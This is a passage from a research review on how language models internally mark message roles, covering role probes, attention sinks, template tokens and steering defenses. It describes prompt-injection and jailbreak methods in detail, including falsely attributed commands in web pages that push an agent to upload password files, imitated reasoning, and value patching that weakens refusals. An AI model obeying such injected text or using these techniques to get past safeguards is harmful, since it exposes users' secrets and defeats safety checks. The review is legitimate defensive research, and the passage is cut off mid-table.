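A low value means that the assistant version is far from the other two, which are close together. The researchers computed the same ratio for the other two roles. They counted a layer as marking the assistant role if the assistant's ratio was the lowest of the three in at least 80 percent of the test texts. Of 25 open models, 13 had at least one such layer beyond the first third of their layers. In gpt-oss-20b, every layer in the last third qualified. When asked who had written the messages in assistant tags, the model also named itself for 77 percent of them. The assistant tag therefore still affects the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, the model that Ye and colleagues studied most closely, when the wording is neutral.

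This doesn't settle the case of prompt injection, which depends on the difference between user and tool text. Li and colleagues didn't test the tool role, and their two external roles, user and system, were harder to tell apart from each other than from the assistant role. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between assistant and external messages was 99 percent as large in the last third of the text as in the first, but the difference between user and system messages was only 50 percent as large, and these texts were short. Formatting also contributed to the assistant difference, because that model's template adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages. Without the block, and with reasoning turned off, the number of layers that distinguished the assistant version fell from all 64 to 9.

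Other evidence suggests that models rely on more than wording. Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent a particular message. Some conversations had misleading wording and no message structure, and others had misleading structure around random text. All the models often made mistakes in both kinds. Some depended more on wording and others more on structure. Edelman and colleagues explain this as another case of shortcut learning, since the wording, the apparent structure and the real tags almost always agree in training.

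### Scores and successful attacks

Ye and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. One adds text that imitates the model's own reasoning, and the other places a command in a web page and falsely states the command's source. For both, they compared the attack's success rate with the probe's score for the injected text, measured before the model began its reply.

**Commands in web pages.** An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a web page that contained a command to upload a file of passwords and keys. Ye and colleagues tested the same command in 212 framings, varying only the text around it. Some framings attributed the command to the user, others attributed it to a tool or the assistant, and 30 gave no source. The actual tag was always the tool tag. Over 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 percent in the group with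 the highest. Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent by Userness.

The researchers tested whether the claim makes the attack succeed and Userness only reflects the claim. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted success from both Userness and the claimed role. The coefficient for Userness was 6.01 (standard error 1.30), so among framings that claimed the same role, a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high (e^0.601).

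**Imitated reasoning.** The second set of 626 trials, run on gpt-oss-20b, used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety test. Each request was tried once with added text that imitated the model's reasoning style and once with text that made the same argument in ordinary language. The success rate rose from 9 percent in the group of trials with the lowest CoTness to 90 percent in the group with the highest. Rewriting the imitated reasoning in ordinary language lowered its average CoTness from 79 to 29 percent. Across six models, the rewriting lowered the average success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

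On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the pronouns lowered CoTness by 4 points and the success rate by 3, while changing only the sentence structure lowered them by 37 and 35. This is good evidence that style affects both. The evidence that CoTness predicts anything beyond style is weaker, because the 626 trials mix imitations with rewritten texts. The groups with low CoTness probably contain mostly rewritten texts, and those with high CoTness mostly imitations. More than 80 percent of the imitations succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, so a 90 percent success rate in the top group adds little evidence.

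The imitations also had a higher average CoTness (79 percent) than the model's real reasoning (68 percent). Ye and colleagues suggest that the imitations exaggerate the features the model associates with reasoning. If so, the score measures both how strong the style is and whether the model takes the text to be its own.

These success rates come from 2025 models. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning, apparently because they treat reasoning that doesn't sound like their own as suspect, which would also be a judgment based on style. Gupta and Tembey have since adapted role probes to detect injections.

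### Whether role confusion causes the attacks to succeed

Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single graphics card and got results in the same direction. But he disputes the conclusion that what the probe measures causes attacks to succeed. The probe's score might predict a successful attack while something else in the model causes the success.

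He gives two reasons to suspect this. First, about 95 percent of the difference between the vectors of imitated and rewritten reasoning lay outside the directions that the role probe measures. Second, when he compared only texts of the same style, the score no longer predicted success. He also tried to change the role signal directly, but the results were inconclusive.

Neither reason is strong. A handful of random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would capture well under 1 percent of such a difference, so 5 percent is a substantial share, and even a small share can matter. On the second reason, Mogford used only 16 harmful requests, and texts of one style have similar scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

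Charles Ye, the paper's first author, replied on the forum as charlescye and agreed that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements" of the model's role feature, not the vector that causes the behavior. His early attempts at steering (pushing the internal vectors along such a direction) had looked promising but proved unreliable. He wrote that the paper claims role confusion causes prompt injection to succeed, which doesn't require the probe's direction to be the cause.

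Ye supports this with a method that economists call instrumental variables. When researchers can't change a suspected cause directly, they find something else that changes it and check whether the outcome changes too. In the web-page trials, the instrument is the framing, which changes Userness while the command stays the same, and success rises and falls with Userness. This correlation could mean that role confusion causes success, that success causes role confusion, or that a third factor causes both. Success can't cause role confusion here, because the researchers measured Userness before the model replied. A third factor would have to vary with the real tags when the content is fixed, respond to false claims about the source, and influence whether the model complies. Ye argues that anything with all three properties is the perceived role itself, or a part of it. He concedes that the argument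 is weaker for imitated reasoning, because rewriting a text changes many things at once.

The argument has a gap because a framing can affect Userness and compliance separately, and the feature that drives compliance need not respond to real tags at all. For example, a line that looks like the start of a new message might raise Userness and also make the command stand out from the article around it. If the model acts because the command stands out, Userness would still predict compliance without causing it. To be a valid instrument, a framing must affect compliance only through Userness. Controlling for the claimed role reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since framings that claim the same role still differ in layout and punctuation. Closing the gap requires changing the model's representation of the role without changing the prompt.

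## Attention studies of delimiters and first tokens

Attention weights record how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Delimiters of many kinds receive heavy attention, but heavy attention to a role tag may not mean that the model uses the role information in it. The most attended token in a prompt is often the first one, a symbol that is the same in every prompt and so carries no information about any particular prompt.

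### What an attention weight leaves out

Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned weights. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, give the formula for one head. Token i has a query qᵢ, and each token j that it may draw on has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The weight of token j is

αᵢⱼ = e^(qᵢ · kⱼ) / (the sum of e^(qᵢ · kₗ) over all tokens l that i may draw on),

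and the head's output at token i is

oᵢ = the sum of αᵢⱼvⱼ over the same tokens.

Token j therefore contributes αᵢⱼvⱼ, whose length depends on both the attention weight αᵢⱼ and the length of the value vector vⱼ. For example, a weight of 0.2 on a value of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.4, five times as long as the 0.08 from a weight of 0.8 on a value of length 0.1. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports that the model's special tokens receive less attention by this value-weighted measure than by the raw weights.

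Value-weighted attention still doesn't measure how much of a tag's contribution depends on the role. Suppose a role tag has the value vector (2, 0.1) when the role is user and (2, −0.1) when it is tool. With an attention weight of 0.2, the tag contributes a vector of length about 0.4 in both cases. But the two values differ by only 0.2, so changing the role moves the output by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

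A delimiter can also influence a model by changing how much attention other tokens get. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct look up a key in a list whose entries were separated by either line breaks or spaces. Attention to the correct key relative to the other keys was 25 percent higher with line breaks than with spaces, and the choice of delimiter strongly affected performance. A marker could therefore matter even if the model gives it little attention when answering.

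### The separator token in BERT

Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through a version of BERT with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Each passage had up to 128 tokens and consisted of two paragraphs, with a separator token after each. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators received more than half of all attention. An even split across tokens would have given them about 1/64.

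More than 90 percent of the separators' attention went to themselves and each other. This suggests they were not collecting information about their paragraphs for other tokens to read, since they should then have attended broadly to the text.

A head in layer 8 suggested a different explanation. In this head, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the most attended word is the correct verb 86.8 percent of the time. Words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. These words aren't the object of any verb, but their attention weights must still sum to 1, so most of the weight goes to the separator.

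To test this, Clark and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's prediction error. BERT began attending heavily to separators at layer 5, and from that layer onward, small changes in this attention had very little effect on the error.

Delimiters can still carry information. BERT's segment vectors already marked which paragraph each token came from, so the model had little need to get that information from the separators. The probing study of BERT's token representations described earlier found that separators carried much of the information about position. The special token at the start of every passage also attended very broadly in the last layer, where BERT uses its vector to judge whether the second paragraph follows the first. Training can evidently make a special token collect information when the task requires it.

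### Attention sinks

Large language models have similar resting places. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines an attention sink as a token that receives exceptionally high attention despite carrying little information. In models that read from left to right, it lists first tokens, strong delimiters and words with little meaning. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80 percent of attention goes to the first token, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

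Xiao and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, when they found that models perform worse if software discards these tokens to save memory. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured the same effect by limiting a model's attention to the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. On texts of 20,000 tokens, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.9. Dropping the first four tokens while using the same amount of memory raised it to 10.9.

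Gu and colleagues attributed sinks to the requirement that attention weights sum to 1, which forces a head to put surplus attention somewhere. Sun and colleagues (2024) linked them to *massive activations*, a few numbers in a token's vector that are far larger than the rest.

Barbero and colleagues investigated the purpose of attention sinks. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

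A trained model still depends on the first token. If a sink takes 95 percent of a head's attention, the other tokens share the remaining 5 percent. Without the sink, the same matching scores would give those tokens all of the attention, making their contributions 20 times as large.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent tokens from mixing too much. A change in one token can reach another along many paths through the layers, and the strength of each path depends on the product of the attention weights along it. If a two-layer path has a weight of 0.5 in each layer, the product is 0.25. If a sink absorbs 90 percent of the attention in both layers, each weight falls to 0.05 and the product to 0.0025. When they changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread to other tokens' vectors much more if they had also removed the first token.

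Attention sinks may help a role marker by keeping the vectors of a user's request and an attacker's email more distinct, but they could also hurt it, because the marker's signal has to reach the content tokens through the same paths that mix those vectors.

Tokens other than the first also receive idle attention. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on excerpts from novels. Of the attention that did not go to sinks, 17.3 percent went to function tokens at least 65 tokens back. The paper calls these tokens anchors because they hold none of the content the model needs but keep the attention formula's denominator at its usual size. A role tag many tokens back could receive attention for the same reason.

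### Template tokens as sinks

Some chat template tokens become attention sinks. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the first three tokens in DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, were all sinks. The first was the usual start-of-text token, and the other two came from the chat template. All three became sinks at the same layer and remained sinks for the same number of layers. Their residual stream vectors were orders of magnitude longer than those of ordinary tokens, but their keys and values were shorter.

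These template tokens may be attention sinks only because they come so early. An experiment could test whether the position or the token itself is responsible by moving the same tag later in the prompt, or by putting a different token in its original position.

However, Wong and colleagues also found secondary sinks, which form in the middle layers and can appear anywhere in the text. In one text, the token at position 1,120 behaved normally until layer 22, where the feed-forward network turned its vector toward that of the first token. Secondary sinks were usually tokens with little meaning. They occurred in several families of Qwen models, but not in the Llama 3.1 or Phi-4 models tested. A role tag in the middle of a conversation might become a secondary sink, but these tests used long reasoning traces, not conversations with many role tags.

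If a tag becomes a sink, it may be a poor source of information about its role from that layer on. Wong and colleagues counted a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the first token was above 0.95. At that similarity, at least 90 percent of a vector's squared length lies along a direction that all sinks share, so at most 10 percent can be specific to the tag. A small share can still be readable, as the calculations for segment embeddings showed, and other tokens may have copied the role before the tag became a sink. But a high attention weight on such a tag would mostly reflect the shared direction.

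### Models trained without sinks

If sinks only absorb surplus attention, a model that can switch off its heads shouldn't need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by adding a gate after each head. If Y is the head's output and X is the current token's vector as it enters the layer, the gated output is

Y′ = Y × σ(XW),

where W is a learned matrix and σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 lets the head contribute nothing, wherever its attention goes. The table shows results for models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

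| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 | 58.8 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 | 60.8 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 | 60.1 |
| Gate on the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 | 59.2 |

With a separate gate for each head, the sink nearly disappeared and the model improved slightly. In the last row, gating the values removed most of the massive activations but left much of the sink, so the two can occur separately. Making the gates less able to close raised first-token attention back to 45.1 percent.

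The largest difference in behavior appeared on long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models with and without gates to handle 32,000 tokens. At that length, the models scored almost the same on RULER, a long-context test (79.8 with gates and 79.5 without). After an adjustment extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model relied on its sink to regulate attention and that the sink adapted poorly to the change. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cautions that the models' architecture and the length of the texts don't match those of current systems.

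A model can therefore learn to work without heavy attention to its first token, which supports the view that this attention doesn't serve to retrieve information. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning and prediction, but not conflicts between a system message and a user message. Gated models would be good for studying role tags because attention that remains on a tag is less likely to be surplus.

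### Separators that store information

Most attention to BERT's separators had little effect, but punctuation in newer models can hold useful summaries. Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They discarded the keys and values of most tokens, so that later tokens could no longer attend to them. They always kept the first three tokens and a window of recent ones, and in one version they also kept separators such as commas, periods and line breaks.

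| Tokens kept | Share of keys and values kept on GSM8K | GSM8K score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.8 | 65.7 |
| First 3, separators, last 256 | 47.4% | 77.2 | 64.7 |
| First 3, last 256 | 26.0% | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| First 3, last 380 | 47.5% | 70.9 | 63.4 |

When the model kept separators, it did almost as well as with full attention. Without them, its math score fell by 7.5 points, and using the same amount of memory for a longer window recovered only 1.2 of those points. Keeping tokens at regular intervals also worked much worse than keeping separators. Chen and colleagues conclude that a separator condenses the text before it. This makes sense in a left-to-right model, where a comma can draw only on the text that precedes it.

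The separators in this experiment were punctuation marks, not role tags. If the result carries over, a closing tag could hold a summary of its message, and later tokens might attend to it for the message's content. Heavy attention to the tag would then be unrelated to who wrote the message. *Think in Sentences* (2026) added special delimiters between sentences, which improved step-by-step reasoning and received much more attention than ordinary punctuation. Here too, one can't tell from the attention what the model got from the delimiters.

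Image generators show most clearly that two sinks can look alike and do different things. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that intervening on the tokens that received the most attention in SD3 did not reduce image quality. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, got a different result with Qwen-Image. This generator puts the user's description in a chat template, passes it through a language model, and builds the image from the resulting vectors. These include the vectors of five template tokens that close the user's message and open the assistant's. On short descriptions, these five tokens received 76 percent of the attention from image tokens to text.

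The five vectors contained almost nothing about the requested object at the input. Replacing them with an average over 100 other descriptions usually left the image nearly unchanged. Li and colleagues then blocked the template tokens' attention inside the generator. The object still appeared when these tokens could not attend to the description, but it disappeared within the first two layers when they could not attend to the developing image. The template tokens apparently took the object's identity from the image and stored it for later layers.

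Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that not all attention to the template was important. The generator scored 75.5 on a test of object accuracy after they removed the 288 heads that attended most to the description, and 69.6 after they removed the 288 that attended most to the template. Removing 288 random heads lowered the score to 51.3, so the heads that attended most to the template were less important than an average head. Unlike a chat model, the generator lets tokens attend in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a delimiter can enter a network with almost no information, attract attention as an attention sink does, and carry important information a few layers later.

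### Safety decisions in the template region

In chat models, the strongest evidence that template tokens affect a decision concerns refusals. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the template region, which they define as the fixed tokens between the user's request and the reply, including the tag that closes the user's message and the header that opens the assistant's. They compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

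For each head, they measured how much the last token before the reply attended to the request and to the template region. On harmful requests, some heads shifted their attention strongly from the request to the template region. One head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended to the noun "tea" when the request was harmless, and to the word "assistant" in the header when it was harmful.

That shift alone could be another case of surplus attention, so Leong and colleagues also changed the values that the last token received. While the model processed a harmful request, they replaced the values at either the template tokens or the request's own tokens, in separate runs, with those from a harmless request. A linear probe on the last layer then estimated whether the model would comply.

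Replacing the template values in a few heads greatly increased the estimated compliance. Replacing the request's values had little effect, and in most models a large gap remained even when they were replaced in many heads. The model's assessment of the request at the last token therefore depended mainly on information about the request already present at the template tokens.

The effect also appeared in actual replies. When Leong and colleagues replaced template values throughout the reply without changing the wording of the request, the models complied with harmful requests about as often as under specialized attacks, and sometimes more often. Successful attacks that did change the wording also weakened the signal of harmfulness in the template region, while in failed attacks that signal rose sharply in the middle layers.

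Leong and colleagues saw this dependence as a weakness and tried to reduce it. They used a probe from the template region to monitor each token of the reply, and added the harmfulness direction to the model's vectors whenever the probe detected harmful content. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model and attack | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, fixed attack prompt (AIM) | 89.3 | 0.0 |
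| Gemma-2-9B, prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 94.3 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, computed suffixes (AmpleGCG) | 62.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 56.6 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, computed suffixes (AmpleGCG) | 29.6 | 3.1 |

These experiments show that template tokens can carry information that determines the reply, but that information was about whether the request was harmful. The two runs had identical role tags and differed only in the request. The template region may have come to store this information simply because it always comes just before the reply. Leong and colleagues also left out the opening tag of the user's message, because it comes before the request and can't contain anything about it. But a content token would have to draw on that tag to identify its own role.

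### Testing attention to role tags directly

Edelman and colleagues show why attention patterns alone can't establish whether a model relies on role markers. They constructed a small two-layer attention model that identifies who sent a message. Its first layer stores a summary of the message's content at the boundary where the message ends, and records which role tokens come right after the start of a message. The second layer can read the content summary, the role token or both. The attention weights determine where it reads, but separate weights determine how much each kind of information counts. Two such models could therefore attend to the same positions while one relies on the message's style and the other on its role.

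Absent attention to a role tag is better evidence of how the model uses the tag than high attention is. If no head at the reply position gives noticeable weight to the tool tag at layer 25, that position isn't getting the role directly from the tag at that layer, though it could still be getting it from content tokens that copied it earlier. When the weight is high, the tag may be providing its role, a summary of nearby text, or nothing. A change in attention can help detect an injection in any of these cases.

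A direct test would put the same email in a user message in one run and a tool message in another, at the same position. For each head, researchers could multiply the attention weight on the opening tag by the difference between the tag's two value vectors, which would show how much the role changes that head's output. Blocking attention to the tag would be less reliable because it also changes the other weights. If the tag receives 80 percent of a head's attention, blocking it makes every other weight five times as large, which could change the model's behavior even if the tag carries no information. A better test would keep the weights fixed and replace only the tag's value vector with the one from the other role, starting at a chosen layer. Leong and colleagues used almost this method for harmful and harmless requests, but no published study appears to have used it to compare a user tag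 with a tool tag.

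## Patching and steering experiments

Activation patching and steering change a model's internal vectors without changing the prompt, unlike the tests in which Ye and colleagues reworded the prompt. Patching copies all or part of a vector from one run into another. Steering adds or removes a fixed direction. Either method can show that the output depends on the part of the vector it changes, but showing that this part represents a role is often harder.

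### Patching a choice between two tools

Yu and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B pairs of prompts that required it to name one of two tools, weather or calc. In one pair, the user messages are "Show me the weather in Reykjavik now." and "Could you compute 24 plus 76?" Both prompts have the same system message and the same number of tokens. As the model processes the arithmetic prompt (the recipient), the researchers replace the residual stream vector at a chosen layer, at the last token before the reply, with the vector from the same layer and position in the weather run (the donor). The remaining layers then run as usual. If the model now names the weather tool, the copied vector held enough information to determine the choice.

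Counting changed choices doesn't show how close each choice was, so the researchers also measure a logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Here the measure is

m = logit of "weather" − logit of "calc",

and "weather" is e^m times as probable as "calc". In Llama-3.1-8B, the average m on the arithmetic prompts was −7.95, which makes "calc" about 2,800 times as probable as "weather". After the swap at layer 16 it was +6.36, which makes "weather" about 580 times as probable as "calc". The patch therefore shifted the logit difference by 14.3. A flip is a case in which m changes sign.

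In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing the whole vector shifted m by less than 0.3 at layer 14, by 1.2 at layer 16, and by 34.4 at layer 18, where every choice flipped. Other interventions had much smaller effects in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the donor's vector shifted m by 25.5 at layer 18, while a random direction shifted it by −0.87 and patches at other positions by less than 0.18. Information about the tool apparently reaches the last token at around layers 16 to 18. Before that, later layers can still retrieve it from the words of the request, whatever the last token contains.

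### Swapping only the role direction

Yu and colleagues then tested how much of this effect came from a single direction d, which they meant to represent the assigned role. They took the average vector over prompts that authorized a command, subtracted the average over prompts that treated the command as data, and scaled the result to length 1. These prompts came from their probing experiment, not from the tool-choice pairs. If h is the recipient's vector and h_D the donor's, the two partial swaps are

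role direction only: h + [d · (h_D − h)]d

everything else: h_D − [d · (h_D − h)]d.

Suppose the donor's vector minus the recipient's is (5, 0) and d is (0.6, 0.8). The part along d is then 3d, or (1.8, 2.4), and the rest is (3.2, −2.4). The table shows the results for 100 pairs.

| Layer | Shift, whole vector | Shift, role direction only | Shift, everything else | Flips, role direction only | Flips, everything else |
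|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 1.21 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 34.42 | 28.51 | 5.23 | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 41.05 | 33.26 | 6.81 | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 47.11 | 38.64 | 7.52 | 98% | 7% |

From layer 18, a single direction, d, in a space of thousands of dimensions accounts for most of the effect. Both prompts in a pair contain a user request that the model should carry out, so they differ in the tool but share the same role tag and assigned role. If d represented only the role, donor and recipient would have nearly equal components along it, and swapping those components would change almost nothing. But the swap shifted m by 28 to 39 logits, so d must also carry information about the tool.

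The way the researchers constructed d may explain this. Like the probes trained on the same prompts, d may reflect both the role and whether the model is about to calculate or summarize. A request for arithmetic could then easily differ from a request for the weather along d.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how sensitive the model is to a change along the direction, not the effect of a difference in role. They add that this sensitivity doesn't establish how an unmodified model uses the direction when it chooses.

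They also conclude that the role is readable before it is "actionable", since their probes detected it at layers where swapping only the role direction did nothing. But swapping the whole vector at those layers did almost nothing either, because the last token didn't yet hold the information about the tool. The early null result therefore isn't specific to the role direction.

A cleaner test of the assigned role would use the same command in both runs, authorized in one and quoted as data in the other. To test the role tag, researchers could swap the vectors at an email's words between a run with a user tag and a run with a tool tag. If the swap at layer 20 made the model more likely to obey a command in the email, the vectors at those words would still carry information from the tag at that layer, and later layers would be using it. Repeating the swap at every layer would show at which layers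 this holds. Yu and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

### Steering agents under attack

Patching needs a donor run, which a defender wouldn't have when an attack arrives. Steering needs only a direction. Yu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with simulated tools while some of the tool output contains an attacker's commands. At a chosen layer and token, they changed the vector to

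h′ = h − λ · max(0, h · d − μ) · d,

where μ is the average component along d on harmless prompts and λ sets the strength. The edit leaves a vector unchanged if its component is below μ. If the component is 5 and μ is 3, a strength of 1 lowers it to 3. A strength of 32, which they used in these tests, lowers it to 5 − 32 × 2 = −59. At that strength, the edit can push a vector far past the harmless average instead of returning it there.

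They compared the role direction with a direction fitted to outcomes, which is the average vector in runs the attacker hijacked minus the average in runs where the model resisted. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in 240 new runs per model on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace.

| Direction used in the edit | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 32.5 |
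| Role direction | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Random direction | 34.2 | 32.1 |
| Fitted to hijacked runs | 21.2 | 19.5 |

The role direction did no better than a random direction, although the same kind of edit with it had lowered attack success from 46 to 26 percent on simpler artificial prompts. The direction fitted to hijacked runs also helped, though less, against kinds of attack left out of the fitting, where the attack success rate on Qwen was 24.6 percent.

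This success is weak evidence that the model uses information about the source. Just before the next action, hijacked and resisted runs also differ in what the model is about to do, so the edit may suppress the planned action without affecting how the model represents the email. Copying whole vectors between runs has the same weakness, because the copied vector contains everything that differs between the runs at that point, including any plan to call the attacker's tool. A vector from a hijacked run, inserted at layer 20, raised attack success in resisted runs to 65.4 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for a random direction. The reverse swap lowered attack success in hijacked runs to 15.2 percent.

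The effect of the edit depended heavily on which tokens were edited. On a separate set of 96 runs, attacks on Qwen succeeded 84.4 percent of the time without an edit. Editing the last token before the action lowered this to 31.3 percent, editing the tokens of the injected command lowered it to 28.1 percent, and editing a random token left it at 83.3 percent. The result for the injected command is the most relevant to role markers, because a marker should label those tokens as data. Something in their vectors at layer 20 affects whether the model obeys, but it could be the role or the command's content or urgency.

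Editing only the last token worked less well deeper in the network. Attack success was 31.3 percent with the edit at layer 20 but 54.2 percent at layer 24, and in runs of three or more steps it rose from 38.6 to 84.1 percent. Extending the layer 24 edit to the whole tool output brought the overall rate back down to 32.3 percent. The last-token edit may work less well at layer 24 because the model attends to the unedited tool text again. Attention to the text around the tool output rose from 0.312 to 0.445 between the two layers, but Yu and colleagues caution that this doesn't identify the cause.

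A direction fitted to one kind of source rarely worked on another. The direction fitted to artificial tool output lowered attack success on that output from 85.2 to 15.4 percent, but barely changed it for Slack messages or stored memories. Even within AgentDojo, the Slack direction lowered attack success on a set of office tasks only from 31.2 to 30.5 percent. A direction that captured one signal shared by all outside text should have transferred, so either the model has no such signal, or the directions mostly captured features of a particular source or set of tasks.

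**Attacks that adapt.** Disguising the command also weakened the effect. The direction from tool output lowered the success rate of plainly worded attacks from 85.1 to 8.5 percent, but only from 62.1 to 48.5 percent when the attacker replaced letters with similar-looking digits. A fixed direction gave no protection against attacks on Llama that adapted to the defense, which succeeded 27.4 percent of the time with it and 26.3 percent without it.

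### A user–tool direction in two models

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, steered along an axis more closely related to the role tag. This axis, identified with a role probe, separates user text from tool text. Steering along it alone changed how often attacks succeeded in gpt-oss-20b, but not in Qwen3-30B at a comparable strength. Steering Qwen3-30B along a direction fitted to behavior did change the success rate.

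Earlier steering attempts by Charles Ye and Owen Mogford were unreliable or inconclusive. The result for gpt-oss-20b is relevant to the dispute over whether role confusion causes prompt injection to succeed, because the wording of the prompt stayed the same. But in this model the role axis overlaps substantially with the direction that separates injections the model follows from those it resists. The overlapping part could be responsible for the effect, whether or not it represents the source of the text. The method also failed in Qwen3-30B, so the result from the one model in which it worked may not generalize.

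Russinovich tested the directions fitted to behavior more strictly than is usual. Subtracting a direction from the injected text had to reduce obedience to the command, adding it had to increase obedience, and the model had to remain able to carry out tasks in both cases. An edit that merely damages the model could reduce obedience, since a confused model may fail to complete the attack, but it would be unlikely to increase obedience. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5 to 55.8 percent.

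Another direction, which Russinovich calls "prohibition", separated attacks cleanly in new examples, but steering with it changed the attack success rate of about 30 percent by no more than half a percentage point. He concludes that the direction encodes the outcome of the model's decision, not its cause.

### Good separators that steer poorly

Balp-Straffon and colleagues found the same gap between reading and steering in conflicts between system and user demands. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely follows the system in such conflicts, on four pairs of demands: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and starting the reply with "Hello" or "Greetings". Each pair appeared in both arrangements, with 96 samples per arrangement, so every steering setting produced 768 replies.

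A simple count of replies that met the system's demand would have been misleading. In one setting the count was 27.6 percent, but 98.3 percent of the replies were repetition loops. The researchers therefore had a set of rules label the quality of each reply and calculated

genuine system compliance = (genuine replies that follow the system) / (all genuine replies).

If 600 of 768 replies are genuine and 150 of those follow only the system's demand, the rate is 25 percent. The table compares directions added at layer 12.

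| Direction | Strength | Genuine system compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.2% |
| Best at separating the outcomes | Not stated | 15.6% |
| Probe for one pair of demands | 5 | 11–26% |
| Average of the four probes | 5 | 39.5% |
| Average of the four probes | 7 | 53.0% |

The classifier that best separated the two outcomes used the difference between their average vectors, with more weight on less noisy directions. This weighting helps classification but can hurt steering. Suppose each vector has two numbers. In replies that follow the system, the first number averages 2 higher, with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 0.2 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Dividing each difference by its variance gives weights of 2/4 = 0.5 and 0.2/0.0004 = 500, so the classifier depends almost entirely on the second number. If later layers respond mainly to the first, adding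 the classifier's direction will hardly affect the reply.

The 53 percent averages very uneven results. Six of the eight arrangements exceeded 65 percent at the best strength, while the other two stayed near zero. Compliance with the system reached 85 percent when the system asked for plain text and the user for JSON, but steering didn't help when the requests were swapped. For this pair, the direction seems to have pushed the model toward plain text no matter who had asked for it. The results for tense were similarly lopsided, and their scoring was unreliable. The scoring program treated an absence of past-tense verbs as evidence of the present tense, so it gave credit for a future-tense reply that began "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money".

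The list and greeting conflicts are better evidence of an effect tied to the system message, since compliance rose in both arrangements. Even in those conflicts, the probes had learned which demand the model would follow rather than which message it came from. Balp-Straffon and colleagues limit their causal claim to this model and these four conflicts.

### Compliance regardless of who gave the instruction

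In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) tried to make a model treat system messages with the deference it shows to social authority. Zeng expanded the set of conflicting demands from *Control Illusion* to 120,000 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes at the last token before the reply predicted whether the model would follow the demand that should have priority, the other one, or neither. Their AUROC exceeded 0.89 for every kind of conflict and leveled off at around layer 10. The probe for conflicts between system and user was nearly perpendicular to all the probes for social authority, so the model doesn't seem to represent the two kinds of priority in the same way.

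Zeng also estimated how much each demand contributed to the first word of the reply. For each token of a demand, the calculation takes what every attention head copies from it to the last position, and measures how far that raises or lowers the logit of the predicted word. Summing over heads, layers and tokens gives C_A for the demand with priority and C_B for the other. The share of the demand with priority is

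S_A = C_A/(C_A + C_B),

and S_B is the share of the other. The table shows percentages of prompts, except in the last column, which appears to count only the cases with opposite signs.

| Conflict | S_A is at least as large as S_B | Shares have opposite signs | S_A is the positive share |
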